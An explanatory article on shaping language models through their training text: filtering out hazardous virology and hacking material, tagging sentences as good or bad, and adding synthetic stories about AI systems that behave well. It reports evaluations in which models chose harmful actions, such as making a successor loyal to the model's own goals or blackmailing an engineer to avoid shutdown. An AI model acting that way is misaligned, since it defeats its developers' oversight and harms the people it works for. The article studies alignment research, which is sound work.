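Such filters can also remove useful knowledge. General knowledge survived in the tests, but they left out virology and medical genetics, the subjects closest to the deleted text. A model that knows little virology is less useful to a doctor, and none of the scores measure that loss. Better classifiers would reduce the damage, as the smaller deletions in the final stage suggest, but no classifier can separate medical knowledge from weapons knowledge when the same facts are useful for both.

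Filtering the training text also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant paper's abstract before each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against further training and such a prompt together. This weakness matters most for models that can search the web, although a person who can find the right paper has less need of the model. A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from the weakness by giving only trusted users a version connected to a database of sensitive material.

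The team also tried adding false biology to the filtered corpus. This didn't help and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology made the models better at guessing.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied a filter to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. The model had been getting steadily better at hacking as its training went on. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general midtraining text and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding material. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

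| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The filter took away 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the new model would otherwise have gained over K3, or about a sixth.

One reason for the small effect is that the filter came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so Moonshot didn't repeat the original pretraining, and the model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security. Another possible reason is that a model that is very good at reading code can find many flaws without having read about hacking, whereas it can't work out an obscure fact about a virus from the rest of the corpus. Moonshot's comparison can't separate these explanations, because doing so would require a model trained without security text from the first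 step.

Moonshot's aim was limited, though. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solves 85.7% of the same tasks, so the filter lowered K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check their own software, but the filter probably made K3.1 Pro less useful to these defenders, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether one plans to fix it or exploit it.

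### Labelling text as good or bad

Filtering the training text is less effective at keeping a model from being rude than at keeping it from learning virology. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but fails for general tendencies, which need no special knowledge. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the results so far.

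Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, keep the bad text and label it. Their method, conditional training, resembles CTRL's codes for star ratings, except that it labels each sentence (or line of code) instead of the whole document. A program scores every sentence and puts a tag in front of it, depending on whether the score reaches a threshold:

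(good) The keys are on the table. (bad) Find them yourself, idiot.

The model then trains on the tagged text by next-token prediction:

loss = −Σ [ln p(tag i | everything earlier) + ln p(sentence i | tag i, everything earlier)]

When people use the model, the program starts the output with the good tag. Suppose 5% of forum replies are insults, and the scorer catches nine in ten of them without mislabelling any polite replies. Then 4.5% of replies get the bad tag, and 0.5% are insults with the good tag. A model that fits this text perfectly produces insults about 0.5% of the time (0.5/95.5) after the good tag, compared with 5% without tags. It has still learned grammar and facts from the insulting replies.

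A filter on whole documents must keep or remove each document in full. If a page has 38 useful sentences and two insults, the filter either keeps the insults or removes the useful sentences too.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, trying to reduce toxic language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. Samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 from the ordinary model and 0.0011 from the model trained with tags. Filtering reduced unwanted text nearly as well as tagging, and did better on the Python code. But for personal information and code, it moved the model's predictions further from GPT-3's than any other method, which Korbak and colleagues take as a sign of lost ability. The tagged models matched ordinary ones on LAMBADA and, after fine-tuning, on GLUE. On programming problems, however, only filtering matched ordinary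 training when models had 100 attempts at each problem.

Tagging also worked better the earlier it started. The score for personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 when they began halfway through and 0.0023 when they began in the last tenth. The tags don't have to cover the whole corpus. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with only a fraction of its text tagged.

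These scores may overstate how well the method works, because the program that tagged the training text also graded the output. An insult the program misses would be tagged as good in training and score well in the test. The models were also far from safe. When another model searched for prompts that would provoke bad output, the models trained on tagged text resisted much better than ordinary ones, but their scores worsened through all ten rounds.

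Labelling training text as good or bad is a poor way to deal with dangerous knowledge, because the model still learns all of it, and anyone with the weights can start the output with the bad tag to draw it out. Labelling is better suited to preventing bad behaviour, where the developer controls the prompt and most users want good behaviour anyway.

### Writing about AI in the corpus

When a base model continues a text about an AI system, it predicts what the system would do based on what people have written about AI. Much of that writing is about AI going wrong. Some researchers worry that training on it could make chat assistants go wrong in the same ways, because an assistant also starts out as a character in a text that the model continues.

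Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on an ordinary corpus. For another, they removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including most text about AI and unflattering portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they added synthetic articles, stories and papers, about 1% of all tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

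The test had 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable action and one harmful but tempting one. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations from about two thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful action, as a percentage.

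| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Choosing at random would score 50, so the ordinary model had little preference either way. The rise from 45 to 51 is therefore weak evidence that gloomy writing makes models worse, and it disappeared on the questions without matching documents. The positive documents had a much clearer effect. Memorising particular situations can't explain it, since it was just as strong on the questions without matching documents, although the same chat model wrote both sets of questions in the same format.

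Some of the effect survived post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on positive documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model that had read about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer picture of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If so, the simple idea that reading about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly is wrong, or at least incomplete.

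Adding the documents late worked nearly as well as including them throughout training. After post-training, the rate of harmful choices was 15.2% when the documents appeared only in an extra billion tokens at the end, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout. A developer could therefore try adding such documents to an existing base model.

The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49 to 45 when documents were included throughout training, and to 47 when they were added late. Tice and colleagues call this drop minimal, but some individual scores fell further. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the score fell from 66 to 55 with documents throughout training. They trained only one model of each kind, so some of these drops could be due to chance, as could the smaller differences in behaviour. The positive documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which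 training a model on one narrow kind of harmful example makes it behave badly in general.

### Documents about Claude

Anthropic has trained its own models on similar documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained the base models behind Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on synthetic documents before any chat training or reinforcement learning. The models learned from these documents by predicting the text, as they had with their original corpus. Some documents discuss Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and others are stories about AI characters who behave well.

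In one of the tests, a model handling a company's email discovers that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Training on a large set of documents and stories cut how often the model resorted to blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude had treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fallen back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In a related test, misbehaviour was more common when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

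The models also remembered the constitution less well, and made up more about it, when Kutasov and colleagues turned the same documents into questions and answers in a chat. They think this is because models already get most of their knowledge from documents, while a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may teach the model that assistants make things up.

It is less clear which part of the stories helps. In the first story experiment, the comparison model didn't go through this stage, so the result doesn't show what the same amount of neutral fiction would have done. Kutasov and colleagues wrote many of their later stories to show good mental health, such as keeping calm in a difficult conversation, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work. A blackmail rate of 19% is also still high. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on these tests, but only after Anthropic had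 combined the documents with better chat examples and more varied reinforcement learning.

### From small models to large ones

Korbak and colleagues' models were tiny, and those in *Deep Ignorance* and *Alignment Pretraining* were well behind the best models of their time. The choice of training text could have a stronger or weaker effect on larger models. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that habits from pretraining become harder to change as models and corpora grow, which would make the choice of text more important. But leading companies do far more post-training than any of these experiments included, and that could remove more of the effect.

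The Claude results are some reassurance that adding text works at scale, since they come from models that Anthropic released, although Kutasov and colleagues have not measured how the effect changes with model size. The case for leaving text out is weaker at scale because a larger model is better able to work out what a filter removed, and Moonshot's result is consistent with that. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material out of their pretraining text, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked.
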